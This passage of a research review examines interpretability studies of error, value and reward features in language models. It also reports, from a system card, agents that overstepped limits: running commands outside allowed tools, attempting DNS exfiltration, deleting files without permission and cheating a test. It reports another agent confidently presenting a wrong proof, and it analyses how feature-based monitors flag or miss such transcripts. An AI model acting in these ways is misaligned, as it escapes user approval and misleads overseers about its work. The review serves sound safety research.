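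It's also doubtful that these features track mistakes. Troitskii and colleagues chose them for their effect on the word "wait", regardless of whether the preceding step was wrong, and reasoning models often write it when nothing is wrong. In the prime number example, the unsteered model had already found a valid answer (2, 19 and 79) when it wrote "Wait, but just to make sure there are no other combinations".

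### Reasoning, or its typical words?

Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, also started from words, choosing ten that are typical of reasoning models. They ranked the 65,536 features of an SAE for the same distilled model by how much of each feature's activity fell near those words. After reading examples for the top 200, they judged that 46 represented uncertainty, exploration or reflection.

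Steering with some of these features improved results. The best of seven features raised accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, from 53.3% to 66.7%, which is only four more problems out of 30. On the larger MATH500, the best result was 95.4%, up from 93.2%.

The features might still respond to the words rather than to the reasoning. Ma and colleagues inserted typical words into web text and tested models including the distilled one, with Galichin and colleagues' dictionary. In that model, the words made 77 of the top 100 features for mathematical reasoning noticeably more active, and 59 of the top 100 for general questions. None of the 40 other features they examined in this model held up against counterexamples. But they selected features by a different method, so these weren't necessarily the 46 that Galichin and colleagues picked.

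In *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026) compared good reasoning with bad reasoning. They trained an SAE on Llama-3.1-8B's activations for 1,000 solutions that had earned high scores in a model's training and 1,000 that had earned low scores. Some features separated the two groups cleanly, but the researchers had chosen those features because they separated the groups in the same data.

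The separation largely reflected whether the solution was complete. A boxed final answer appeared in 99% of the high-scoring solutions and 69% of the low-scoring ones. A classifier given only the length, whether the reasoning section had ended and whether there was a boxed answer had an AUROC of 0.70. In an SAE trained on ordinary text, no single feature met the researchers' threshold for separating the groups.

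### Correcting wrong answers by steering

In *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, Fang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used features to make models change their approach after a wrong answer. They worked with the distilled DeepSeek model and Qwen3-8B and covered five strategies: restating the problem, planning, backtracking, checking the answer another way and trying out a hypothesis.

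For each strategy, the researchers first looked for features whose directions promote keywords typical of that strategy. They steered with each candidate on 50 problems and kept the one that most often made the strategy more evident, as judged by GPT-4o. In later tests with three language models as judges, steering with the backtracking features succeeded 69% to 81% of the time, compared with 55% to 80% for a vector computed from labelled examples of backtracking.

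To correct errors, Fang and colleagues collected wrong answers, added "wait" to the end of the reasoning and steered the model as it continued. A separate trained component picked the strategy for each problem. The table gives the share of wrong answers that each method corrected. AIME25 is another mathematics competition, and GPQA is a set of difficult science questions.

| Model and problems | Adding "wait" only | Vector steering | SAE feature steering |
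|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled DeepSeek, MATH500 | 21% | 22% | 33% |
| Distilled DeepSeek, AIME25 | 1% | 2% | 6% |
| Distilled DeepSeek, GPQA | 6% | 9% | 12% |
| Qwen3-8B, MATH500 | 18% | 21% | 24% |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME25 | 7% | 8% | 14% |
| Qwen3-8B, GPQA | 5% | 8% | 12% |

On average, feature steering corrected about 7 percentage points more of the wrong answers than adding "wait" alone, and 5 points more than vector steering. Its advantage over vector steering clearly exceeds the margin of error only in the first row.

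Fang and colleagues already knew that every answer was wrong, so these features did not detect the mistakes. As with steering code, a developer who didn't know which answers were wrong might also make some correct ones wrong. In Troitskii and colleagues' experiment, the distilled model solved 86% of MATH500. At that accuracy, correcting 33% of the wrong answers would add 4.6 correct answers per hundred problems, and making 5.4% of the correct answers wrong would cancel the gain.

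Fang and colleagues argue that their features represent strategies and not just keywords, because steering with them induced the chosen strategy far more often than directly raising the keywords' scores did. But their main experiments steer at the last layer, after which the model only rescales the activation and converts it into a score for each possible next token. Adding a fixed direction there promotes and suppresses nearly the same tokens at every step, so it also boosts words, but with weights for the whole vocabulary instead of a short list. This objection doesn't apply to features from earlier layers, which also induced the strategies well in Qwen3-8B from about layer 20 of 36. However, Fang and colleagues report error correction only for the last layer.

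### Do mistakes in different subjects look alike?

Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, tested whether signs of error carry over from one kind of reasoning to another. They replaced parts of Llama 3.1 8B with transcoders, sparse dictionaries that imitate what a part of the network computes instead of reconstructing its activations. For each reasoning step, they graphed how the active features influenced one another and the output. They then trained a classifier to recognize wrong steps from statistics of the graph, such as the number of active features and how densely they were connected.

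The table gives the classifier's AUROC on logical expressions, arithmetic expressions and school-level word problems:

| Trained on | Tested on logic | Tested on arithmetic | Tested on word problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.44 |
| Arithmetic | 0.62 | 0.92 | 0.57 |
| Word problems | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| All three | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.71 |

Classifiers transferred somewhat between logic and arithmetic, which both involve evaluating expressions step by step. They transferred almost not at all between either of these and word problems, although word problems also require arithmetic. On arithmetic and word problems, a classifier trained on all three tasks did about as well as one trained on each task separately, so one classifier can learn several signs of error even if they have little in common. But the classifiers used summary statistics rather than the identities of the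 features, so they could have missed an individual error feature that all three tasks share.

Zhao and colleagues also corrected a mistake by changing a single feature. The model was evaluating 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7) and, after correctly adding 5 and 9, multiplied 7 by 14 too early. A feature associated with multiplication was highly active then. Setting it to zero made the model add 7 to 14 first and reach the right answer, 147. The feature caused the error by being active at the wrong time, but it represents multiplication, so a monitor that treated it as an error feature would also flag correct multiplications.

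Models seem to have information about their own mistakes. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025), probes on raw activations from later layers detected with 80% to 90% accuracy whether the first digit of a model's answer was wrong. *Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation* (2026) introduces an SAE that produces one set of feature strengths for a whole reasoning step. Classifiers using these strengths predicted whether a step was correct at least 10% more accurately than always giving the more common answer. Features from ordinary SAEs, which work token by token, could not predict most of the step properties the study tested. Both results rely on classifiers that combine many numbers, so neither identifies a single feature for mistakes.

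None of these studies shows a feature that fires on mistakes in both language and code. The 26 features in Llama-3.3-70B are the best candidates outside code, because they affect self-correction on questions about many subjects. But none of the questions involved programming, and an off-topic answer is a different kind of failure from a wrong one. The code error feature in Claude 3 Sonnet has only one published test outside code, which used a typo. A shared feature could still exist, but the poor transfer between arithmetic and word problems gives reason to doubt that one feature covers mistakes as different as a bug and a false statement.

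## Do language models have features for reward and expected reward?

Mistakes in different subjects may have little in common except that they make success less likely. If a model continually estimated its chance of success, that estimate could signal failure in any task. Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards by trial and error, has exact definitions for such an estimate and for how it changes.

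### Value and temporal-difference error

The *value* of a situation is the total reward an agent can expect from that point on. If $s_t$ is the situation before step *t* and $r_t$ is the reward for that step, then

$$V(s_t) = \mathbb{E}\left[r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots\right]$$

The discount factor *γ*, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The *temporal-difference error*, or TD error, measures how much better or worse a step went than expected:

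$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

Suppose a coding agent gets a reward of 1 if its repair passes a hidden test and 0 otherwise, with *γ* = 1. It starts with a 50% chance of success.

| Step | Reward | Value before | Value after | TD error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finds the faulty line | 0 | 0.5 | 0.8 | +0.3 |
| Breaks another function while editing | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 | −0.6 |
| Undoes the damage, submits and passes | 1 | 0.2 | 0 | +0.8 |

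The value is 0 at the end because no more reward can follow. The TD errors add up to 0.5, which is the total reward minus the starting value. The starting value mostly reflects how hard the task is for the agent, so TD errors remove much of the effect of difficulty. Without this correction, difficulty can make an unrelated feature look like a failure feature.

Neither definition mentions error messages, web pages or anything else that belongs to one kind of task. If rewards use the same scale, a value of 0.2 is equally bad news for a coding agent and a customer-service agent. A feature for reward itself would be less useful as a warning, because it would fire only once the reward arrived. (The "reward-discovery" feature in the next section comes from an agent.)

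It isn't obvious that a language model needs to represent value. Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, motivate their search for it with an idealized agent that chooses action *a* in situation *s* with probability

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \exp\!\left(\frac{Q(s,a) - V(s)}{\tau}\right)$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the value of taking that action, *V* is a version of value suited to this kind of agent, and *τ* sets how random the choices are. The agent's choices therefore reveal only the differences in value between actions. An agent whose two actions are worth 0.9 and 0.8 chooses exactly like one whose actions are worth 0.2 and 0.1, even though the second agent's prospects are much worse. So a model could choose well without representing how well things are going overall.

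### Learning simple tasks from the prompt

In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3 70B three simple tasks. The model's weights stayed fixed, so it could learn only from the earlier steps in its prompt.

In the Two-Step Task, Llama chose left or right, saw an apple or an orange, chose left or right again and received points. Each of 100 runs had 30 rounds, with random choices in the first seven. Llama often found the best route, while the 8B version stayed near chance.

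The researchers used Q-learning to compute TD errors that they could compare with Llama's activations. Q-learning is a standard algorithm that estimates $Q(s,a)$ for every action in every situation. After each step, it adds a fraction of the TD error to its estimate. If the fraction is 0.1, an agent that expected 2 points from its final choice and got 6 would raise its estimate to 2.4.

Q-learning predicted Llama's choices slightly better than a version that uses only the immediate reward, with a negative log-likelihood of 2,729 compared with 2,864 (lower is better). If these totals cover the 4,600 choices that Llama made itself, Q-learning typically gave the actual choice a probability of 0.55, compared with 0.54 for the immediate-reward version and 0.50 for guessing.

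Demircan and colleagues then trained a separate SAE for each task and each of Llama's 80 layers, and looked for features whose strength correlated with the TD errors.

| Task | What Llama did | Correlation with TD error | Effect of setting the features to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-Step Task | Chose actions to earn points | 0.58 (one feature, layer 34) | Fewer points, and choices less like Q-learning |
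| Grid World | Predicted another agent's moves | At least 0.75 (four features, layer 40 onwards) | Worse predictions |
| Graph learning | Predicted the next word in a random walk | 0.60 | Accuracy fell from 24.3% to 18.9% |

A correlation of 0.58 means that the feature and the TD error share about a third of their variance. This figure is slightly inflated, because it is the best match from all 80 layers and the researchers averaged the TD error over the last four steps partly because that gave a good match. However, the feature also jumped when they changed the points or the effects of the actions partway through a run, which a feature that only counted rounds would not do.

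When they ablated this feature, they passed the SAE's reconstruction to the rest of the model, so some of the harm could have come from reconstruction error. They did the same to the feature with the lowest correlation with TD error, and Llama's choices did not become less like Q-learning. This rules out reconstruction error as the main cause, but the control feature may have had nothing to do with the game. Only a few dozen features were active in each dictionary, and removing any important one, such as a feature for seeing the apple, might have done as much harm.

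The researchers also multiplied the feature's strength by −10. The features in later layers then correlated much less with Q-values and TD errors, as one would expect if Llama uses the feature to compute them. But multiplying by −10, like negative clamping in Claude 3 Sonnet, pushes the activation far outside its normal range.

In the Grid World, Llama predicted the moves of Q-learning agents crossing a five-by-five grid, and did so better when the prompt contained the agents' true rewards than when it contained random ones. In a larger grid with random starting points, it also learned to predict moves that the simpler rule of copying the agent's best attempt so far could not predict.

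The graph task had no rewards. Llama read a random walk among 15 words, each linked to four others, so it could predict the next word with at most 25% accuracy. The TD rule can learn how often a walk will visit each word if visits replace rewards. Llama's features matched the resulting TD errors much better (0.60) than they matched surprise at the next word (0.18). After the ablation, the correlation with TD error recovered within a few layers, but the features matched the learned map of the graph less well.

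The graph result makes it more plausible that Llama learns by something like the TD rule. It also makes it less plausible that a TD feature signals failure, because a large TD error in this task means only that the walk went somewhere unexpected, which is neither good nor bad.

Demircan and colleagues found similar correlations in Gemma-2-27B and Qwen-2.5-72B, although neither model played the Two-Step Task as well as Llama. So a model can have features that correlate with TD errors and still make poor decisions.

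### Value neurons and "dopamine" neurons

Xu and colleagues looked for the same quantities in models that reason in text before answering, mainly versions of Qwen 2.5 that other researchers had trained with rewards for correct answers. Here, value is the chance that the model will reach the right answer if it continues from the current point.

Xu and colleagues trained a small network, the value probe, to estimate the chance of success from the activation at one layer. They ranked the numbers in the activation by how heavily the probe weighted them, then removed the lowest-ranked ones. The probe predicted success about as well with less than 1% of the numbers left. They call these remaining numbers value neurons.

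The "dopamine" neurons are named after brain cells whose firing tracks errors in predicting reward. To find them, Xu and colleagues split each solution into paragraphs and had the model finish the solution several times from each break. They used the share of correct endings as the value at that point, and the change in value from one break to the next as the TD error. They then trained a second probe to predict these errors and pruned it in the same way.

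Neuron 1517 in layer 5 peaked when the model found a key step in one solution and dipped where it made a logical error in another. These are selected examples, and the overall match is looser. In the 7B model, the rank correlation between the probe's predictions and the measured TD errors averaged 0.28 across layers, even though the test excluded all changes of 0.3 or less.

Value neurons were modestly predictive before the model began its answer, with an average AUROC of 0.67 across four models and two benchmarks, compared with 0.62 for question length. In the smallest model, question length was the better predictor on both benchmarks. At the end of the answer, the value neurons' AUROC was mostly above 0.8.

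#### What changes when the units are neurons

A value neuron is a single coordinate of the residual stream rather than a dictionary feature. Under superposition, many features share each coordinate, so zeroing a neuron changes the strength of all of them. For example, setting the first coordinate of the activation (3.2, 3.9) to zero lowers the strength of a feature with direction (0.6, 0.8) from 5.04 to 3.12. Removing a neuron is therefore a less precise test than removing a feature.

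The name also fits the group of neurons better than it fits each neuron. In a 7B Qwen model, 1% of the activation is about 36 numbers, and the probe combines them to estimate value, so no single neuron has to represent "this is going well". Because the probe learned from labelled successes and failures, its accuracy shows that the activation contains information about success, but not that the model keeps this information in a separate unit.

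Neurons are easier than dictionary features to compare across models trained from the same base. They usually keep the same positions, so researchers can compare them by number, whereas features from separately trained dictionaries have to be matched first.

#### How far the neurons carry over

Xu and colleagues trained separate probes on MATH500, GSM8K (school-level word problems) and ARC (science questions). The sets of neurons from these probes overlapped more than chance would predict, especially among the highest-ranked neurons. Xu and colleagues also compared a base model with two versions that different groups had trained further with rewards. On MATH500, any two of the three models shared roughly 38% to 45% of their top 1% of neurons, against about 1% expected by chance. Some of the signal must therefore have existed before that training.

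A probe trained on MATH500 with Llama-3.1-8B also worked on GSM8K without retraining, with an AUROC of 0.692, compared with 0.661 for question length alone. Both benchmarks test mathematics, so this is a smaller shift than one from code to web browsing. Xu and colleagues also found value neurons for Python exercises and for following instructions, but they trained new probes for those tasks.

#### What removing them does

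In the 7B SimpleRL-Zoo model, zeroing the top 1% of value neurons in a single layer cut accuracy on MATH500 from 75.2% to between 1.2% and 37.0%, depending on the layer. Zeroing random neurons left it at 74.6% on average. The neurons chosen by the MATH500 probe in layer 2 also mattered on other reasoning benchmarks, but hardly at all for recalling facts:

| Benchmark | Type | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
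| MATH500 | Reasoning | 75.2% | 37.0% |
| GSM8K | Reasoning | 93.0% | 52.8% |
| ARC | Reasoning | 82.2% | 66.2% |
| PopQA | Factual recall | 42.6% | 46.2% |
| EntityQuestions | Factual recall | 27.2% | 24.2% |

Xu and colleagues take this as preliminary evidence that the neurons are specific to reward, but there are at least two other explanations. In one, predicting success before the answer begins largely means recognizing the kind of problem and its difficulty. The model needs the same information to solve the problem, so removing it would ruin the answer whether or not the model estimates its chances of success.

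The removal may instead do general damage that builds up over long answers. If it gave each token a 0.1% chance of derailing the model, about 39% of 500-token solutions would go wrong, but only 0.5% of five-token answers. A fairer comparison would use long answers that involve little reasoning, such as copying out a text.

Some controls count against a purely general explanation. Zeroing neurons chosen by a probe for the next token did no harm, and zeroing positions with unusually large activations did much less harm than zeroing value neurons. But Xu and colleagues list overlap with large activations as a possible confound, as well as the possibility that probes trained on different sets of answers would pick different neurons. They thank Nell Watson for an independent, pre-registered replication but don't report its results.

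### One signal or a new one for each task?

Demircan and colleagues describe their dictionaries as "task-specific" and don't report whether the direction found in one task tracks TD errors in another, so they don't show a shared signal. Xu and colleagues give more evidence of transfer, since neurons chosen on competition mathematics also affect answers to science questions. However, they didn't test a frozen probe across tasks as different as code and web browsing. Neither study therefore shows the transfer expected of a general failure feature.

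In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) kept one direction fixed across very different tasks. They built this direction, which is not an SAE feature, from 300 synthetic conversations in which a player rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule, such as "include a dash", and receives only +1 or −1 as feedback. Once the player has discovered the rule, its next paragraph succeeds when the dash appears. Jiang and colleagues subtracted Qwen3-8B's average activation before that point from its average activation after it.

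The direction separated the two parts of the paragraph with an AUROC above 0.95 on rules not used to build it. But a direction for position in the text would also score well, because the "after" tokens always come later in the paragraph.

The results outside the game are more convincing. On AIME problems, activations were lower along the value direction in solutions where the model backtracked, even at the same point in the text. Steering towards high value made the model backtrack less often and made it more likely to predict that an unfinished solution would succeed. Steering towards low value did the opposite. When Jiang and colleagues asked the model whether the solution was *incorrect*, high-value steering made "yes" less likely, so the direction doesn't simply promote the word "yes". On coding problems, high-value steering produced shorter programs with fewer comments.

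*Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis* reaches a similar conclusion by a different method, training models in a maze with neutral symbols and computing one direction for rewarded paths and another for punished ones. The two directions were nearly opposite. Steering with the punishment direction caused refusals, uncertainty and excessive backtracking on tasks unrelated to the maze, even in models that had never seen the maze. Together, the two studies make a shared direction for "going well" or "going badly" fairly plausible, though an SAE might not assign it to a single feature.

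### Expected success is not correctness

Even a perfect estimate of value would sometimes be high when an answer is wrong. If a model solves a problem in seven attempts out of ten, the value at the start is 0.7 in all ten, including the three that fail. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) trains a probe to predict this average from the activations of one answer. The probe's target is the average reward of other answers to the same prompt, so it learns how well the model tends to do on that prompt, not whether the particular answer is right.

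A model's own estimate can also be wrong. In the `average(scores)` example, a value feature would have become more active when the agent saw the output 3.0, even though the repair later failed the hidden test.

The value axis shows a similar gap. On the AIME problems, it distinguished solutions in which Qwen3-8B's outputs expressed confidence from the others with an AUROC above 0.75, but this measures agreement with the model's stated confidence, not correctness. On coding problems, the axis usually gave correct programs a higher value than altered ones. The difference was clearest when the lines were shuffled, followed by when single letters replaced the variable names, which doesn't stop a program from working. Real bugs were harder to detect. The axis therefore seems to respond partly to how orderly code looks.

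Jiang and colleagues also raised the value without improving the work. They trained 50 copies of the model to prefer an arbitrary word, such as "grapefruit", over other words. The preferred word had the highest value among the options in 21% of trials before training and 36.2% after. They then asked 20 of these models to use their preferred word in function and variable names. The models wrote shorter programs with fewer comments, as they did under high-value steering, although the word had nothing to do with whether the code was correct.

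## Which features are active when language-model agents fail or make progress?

The value axis comes from a guessing game with a reward after every turn. An agent on a long task may get no grade until the end, but before then commands fail, workarounds succeed, and the agent has to decide whether to continue. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic gave only to selected partners for cybersecurity work, describes features that were active in runs like this. Anthropic trained an SAE on a layer about two thirds of the way through the model and looked at which features were active when early versions of the model did things that nobody had asked for.

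### After each failed attempt

In one long coding session, the model lacked something it needed to finish the job and tried a series of increasingly risky workarounds. Several attempts ended in errors, and a "persist-after-failure" feature fired after each one. Features labeled "fallback method" and "changing approach" fired alongside it, up to the last and riskiest attempt. A "reward-discovery" feature, which activates on phrases like "jackpot", activated more strongly as parts of the plan worked.

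The session shows that features with these labels can fire during an agent's own work, not just on text about persistence or jackpots. This goes a little further than the evidence for Claude 3 Sonnet's code error feature, because the failed attempts here were the model's own, whereas the earlier evidence came from short prompts containing errors that researchers had written.

The system card doesn't show that any of these features tracks failure or success in general. Anthropic chose the session because of the model's behaviour, then chose which features to display. It would have had many to choose from, since even a short transcript can produce thousands to millions of feature activations, according to Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026). The system card doesn't say how often these features fire in sessions that went well, or how often they are inactive after a failure.

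The label "persist-after-failure" also combines two things, that an attempt failed and that the agent will try again. In this session they always occurred together. Cases where an agent gives up after a failure would help distinguish them, because a feature for persistence should then be inactive while a feature for failure should still be active. The feature may instead respond to the error messages in the transcript, and testing it on commands that fail without a message would help rule this out.

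The name "reward-discovery" is misleading in a different way, because the agent received no reward. The intermediate successes were steps in a plan that the user had not approved and that Anthropic counts as overly aggressive. If the feature tracks progress at all, it tracks progress towards the agent's current subgoal. A developer who took it as a sign that the task was going well would have been most reassured while the agent was taking steps that should have been stopped.

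Anthropic speculates that the model's drive to achieve the user's goal outweighed its assessment of the risks. Features for security risks and unsafe code were active too, which fits this explanation, but one transcript can't test it. (A later section covers the card's steering experiments, one of which used the unsafe-code feature in this same session.)

### Searching training transcripts for unusual activity

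Anthropic also used features to search large numbers of transcripts from the model's training. It started with a list of concepts, including reward hacking, unsafe behaviour, deception, awareness of being evaluated, and distress. For each concept, an automated system built pairs of contrasting texts and used them to identify matching SAE features. The researchers added features that had seemed notable when they studied individual transcripts.

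They then sampled transcripts from time to time during training and recorded each feature's highest strength in each transcript. They treated a transcript as suspicious if that number reached the 99th percentile of a reference set. Claude sorted the suspicious transcripts into clusters, and the pipeline threw out clusters where the feature had fired for an uninteresting reason, such as the model reading about the concept or writing fiction about it. People reviewed the most concerning clusters that remained.

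One transcript came up because a "strategic manipulation" feature fired while the model searched for, and eventually found, files about how its work would be scored. In another, the model concluded that it could not finish a browser task with the tools it had and found a way to run commands outside those tools. Features for "snooping" and "security bypass" fired as it did so.

In the third published example, the task involved deleting files, but a fault in the training environment left the model without a tool for deleting them, so it emptied them instead. A feature labeled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" fired while the model considered emptying them. The solution was valid, but Anthropic was concerned that rewarding it could teach the model to ignore restrictions.

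The step that removes reading and fiction addresses one of the most common problems with error features, that they may fire on errors in any text. But Claude does this step by reading the transcripts, and the features only narrow down which ones it reads. Finding bad transcripts at the end is therefore little evidence that the features were precise. Anthropic doesn't report how many suspicious transcripts survived the filtering or how many bad ones the features missed.

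A percentile threshold also fixes the alarm rate in advance. For any given feature, about 1% of transcripts like those in the reference set will exceed the threshold, however common misconduct is. With 50 independent features, about 39% of ordinary transcripts would exceed at least one threshold, which is one reason the later filtering matters so much.

The threshold is also biased towards long runs because it uses a feature's highest strength. Suppose a noisy feature reaches a certain strength on one token in a million. About 1% of 10,000-token transcripts contain such a token, which makes that strength the 99th percentile for transcripts of that length. The same threshold would flag nearly 10% of 100,000-token transcripts.

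Anthropic's list did not include failure or success, and the closest concept on it was distress. The card mentions that signs of negative emotion sometimes led the researchers to badly framed training tasks, which they could then fix. Finding such tasks may be a more realistic use for a failure feature than predicting outcomes. A developer with thousands of training tasks would like to know which are impossible, and a feature that is often wrong about single runs could still help if it fires in nearly every attempt at the same broken task.

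### Desperation, frustration and satisfaction

The card's longest records of failure use emotion vectors instead of SAE features. To make a "desperate" vector, researchers take the difference between the model's activations on stories about desperate characters and its activations on other stories. They can do this for any emotion they can name, whereas an SAE may not have learned a feature for it. But the vector can also pick up anything else that the stories about desperation share. Their characters have usually tried several things that didn't work, so the vector may partly represent repeated failure. A high value also doesn't mean that the model feels anything.

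#### 847 commands with no output

In one run, the model needed a command-line tool to answer a simple question, but the tool returned nothing. The model tried 847 times, including by writing results into file names, opening network ports and trying to pass information out through DNS lookups.

The "frustrated" vector peaked early, as the first dozen commands failed. The "desperate" vector rose gradually, then fluctuated. Towards the end, the "sorry" vector rose while the model drafted and redrafted an apology for not having an answer.

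These failures produced no error messages that the vectors could have been responding to. The vectors may have been responding to the model's own words, such as the code comment "# This is getting desperate", which a text search would also have found. The published curves are averages over 2,000 tokens, which is too coarse to show whether the vectors rose after each failed command. Comparing this run with an equally long one in which the tool worked would show how much of the slow rise comes from length alone.

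The "frustrated" vector peaked early, although the failures continued for hundreds of attempts afterwards, so its activation did not track the number of failures. In reinforcement learning terms, the first failures would be worse than expected and give negative temporal-difference (TD) errors, while later ones would be expected. The "frustrated" vector would then behave a bit like a TD error, and the "desperate" vector like a low value. This is only an analogy, since Anthropic didn't estimate the model's chance of success during the run.

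#### Satisfied with a wrong proof

In another run, the model was asked to prove an algebraic inequality that can't be proved as stated. It soon noticed that the problem was underspecified but tried anyway. Activation of the "desperate" vector rose steadily through the failed attempts and stayed high while the model said it was giving up and then kept trying.

The vector's activation fell when the model decided to prove only a trivial case, in which the free variables are zero. The model went over this approach 56 times, and the activation jumped again when the model briefly doubted that the approach would work. Near the end, the "hopeful" and "satisfied" vectors became more active as the model confidently presented its final proof, which was wrong.

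Real success was impossible here, so the "satisfied" vector can't have been tracking it. The vectors fit the model's apparent expectations much better. Desperation fell when the model had found something it could present as an answer and rose again when that answer was in doubt. Anthropic describes a similar pattern in which desperation grew as the model repeatedly failed a test and dropped when it found a way to cheat.

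A monitor that treated falling desperation as a sign of recovery would therefore have been wrong in both situations. A monitor that looked for a long rise followed by a sudden fall might still be useful, because this pattern could mark the point where an agent stops trying to solve the task and starts looking for something that will pass.

#### Trying to write one word and producing another

The card has better evidence about mistakes that a model notices. In roughly 0.01% of training transcripts, the model seems to intend one word or number but writes another, recognizes the error, and repeats it when trying to correct it. Anthropic calls this behaviour answer thrashing, and averaged the emotion vectors over 40 examples of it. "Stubborn", "obstinate" and "outraged" spiked when the wrong answer first appeared, stayed high during the thrashing, and returned to normal when the model recovered.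 "Safe", "content" and "calm" did the reverse.

Each example allows a comparison before and after the error, and forty examples are much stronger evidence than one. The error is also in the model's own output. But in thrashing, by definition, the model detects its error and complains about it, often angrily, so part of the signal may come from the complaints. The examples can't show what the vectors do when the model makes a mistake without detecting it, which is the case that matters most for a monitor.

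#### Positive emotions before destructive actions

For actions such as deleting files without permission, Anthropic did make a matched comparison. It took the turns just before a destructive action and compared them with the turns before a harmless pause for thought in otherwise similar transcripts. Vectors for positive emotions were on average *more* active before the destructive actions, and those for negative emotions less active. (Steering with the vectors pointed the same way.)

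Positive vectors may accompany a readiness to act, which helps when the agent is right but does damage when it's wrong, so they aren't a sign that its work is going well for its user. A rise in negative vectors could mean that the agent has noticed a problem and is about to reconsider.

### One training run that worked and one that did not

These observations all come from inside the agent. In *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026) instead used one model's SAE features to label another model's transcripts. They trained the agent, Alibaba's open model Qwen3-235B, to play Diplomacy, a board game in which seven powers negotiate, form alliances and often betray each other. Most of the agent's reward was for gaining territory.

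The researchers trained a model twice. Its results improved over 25 batches of games in one run and levelled off in the other. The two runs produced 6,400 trajectories, and the standard sample for the analysis was 900 from the successful run. The researchers fed the text to a different model, Gemma 3 27B, and recorded the strengths of 262,000 features from one of its middle layers.

These features show what Gemma represents when it processes the transcripts. The method doesn't use Qwen's activations, so it can't detect anything the agent represented internally but didn't write down. If a feature is active on the agent's failures, the failure or something correlated with it is visible in the text.

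#### A feature that separated the runs early

The two runs earned similar rewards until about the ninth batch. Yan and colleagues trained a classifier on 20 selected features to identify which run a game came from. Its AUROC was above 0.8 from the sixth batch and nearly perfect after the ninth.

Most of the signal came from a single feature, which fires when the agent correctly uses a command called `finish_phase` to end a phase of the game. The agent learned to use the command in the successful run but not in the other. The difference appeared in the feature's activity three batches before it appeared in the rewards.

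This discovery is useful for debugging a training run, but it isn't an early-warning feature yet. Yan and colleagues picked out the feature after they knew which run had failed. With only one run of each kind, any lasting difference between them, even in the style of the agent's messages, would give a high AUROC. A proper test would apply the same feature to new pairs of runs. A developer who suspected the problem could also have counted the `finish_phase` commands without an SAE. As with the "keys" feature in GPT-2, the SAE pointed the researchers to something they hadn't thought of counting.

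"Failure" also has a different meaning here, because the feature distinguishes an agent that is learning from one that isn't. It doesn't indicate whether the agent will win a particular game.

In the successful run, other features showed that the agent had begun to send duplicate messages and write duplicate diary entries. Simple text searches confirmed both trends. The duplicate messages made sense because each message during certain phases earned 0.02 points, but the diary entries earned nothing. A feature for repetition would have covered both behaviors, while a feature for "doing what gets rewarded" would not obviously have covered the diary entries.

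#### How well the hypotheses held up

Yan and colleagues turned the features that changed most during training into hypotheses, such as "the agent increasingly adopts the persona of Napoleon". Single features often seemed uninformative, so they also had a language model group features with similar descriptions. For comparison, other language models summarized the games and proposed hypotheses without using features.

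To test a hypothesis, the researchers showed a language-model judge one 250-token excerpt from early in training and one from late in training, and asked which was which. The judge answered once without the hypothesis and once with it. The last column of the table shows results for people who did a similar task with 18 of the hypotheses.

| Source of the hypotheses | Helped the language-model judge | Raised people's accuracy |
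|---|---|---|
| Groups of features | 26 of 29 | 7 of 12 |
| Single features | 9 of 20 | not tested |
| Summaries by language models | 3 of 14 | 1 of 6 |

A hypothesis about the agent correcting itself mid-thought with words like "Wait" was among the most helpful, raising the judge's accuracy by 53 percentage points.

The first column makes the features look much better than it should, because of how Yan and colleagues chose the excerpts. When the hypothesis is that a behaviour grows during training, the late excerpt comes from a place where the feature fired, and the early excerpt is random. Suppose the behaviour doesn't grow and appears in 10% of excerpts at both stages. The late excerpt will still contain it every time, and the early one only 10% of the time. A judge that relies on this false hypothesis, and guesses when both excerpts contain the behaviour, will be right 95% of the time.

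The significance counts are also hard to reconcile with the paper's examples. The paper lists three hypotheses for single features and three for summaries, and none of the six has a *p*-value below 0.05.

Across 277 responses from 32 participants, the effect of a hypothesis on how well people told the two stages of training apart ranged from a gain of 52 percentage points to a loss of 28, though each hypothesis received only about 15 responses. Yet three developers of the Diplomacy environment had rated the hypotheses from summaries the most helpful (0.90 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.85 for groups of features and 0.63 for single features). An explanation can apparently sound useful to an expert and still make people worse at this task.

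Finally, the researchers added ten of the hypotheses as advice to an untrained Qwen3 model's instructions. Its average score rose from 38.20 to 43.65, or 14%. They report ten games with the advice and ten without, and a *t* of 2.91. If the spreads they give (8.06 and 2.24) are standard deviations, ten games each would produce a *t* of only about 2.06, which is borderline significant. A *t* of 2.91 would require twenty games each. Either way, the experiment tested all ten pieces of advice together, so it can't show which of them helped.

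### From features to written explanations

An ordinary SAE gives a separate set of active features for every token, many of them about syntax or particular words, which makes failures in long transcripts harder to find. The June 2026 *Circuits Updates* describes one remedy, the turn-averaged SAE, which is trained on the residual stream averaged over each user or assistant turn.

One experiment on Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct compared an ordinary sparse autoencoder (SAE) with a turn-averaged SAE. In one example, a user asked for the highest number below 100 that doesn't contain a 9, and the assistant answered 95 (the right answer is 88). The ordinary SAE's strongest features were about digits and arithmetic, while the turn-averaged SAE's strongest feature was about incorrect answers in number puzzles.

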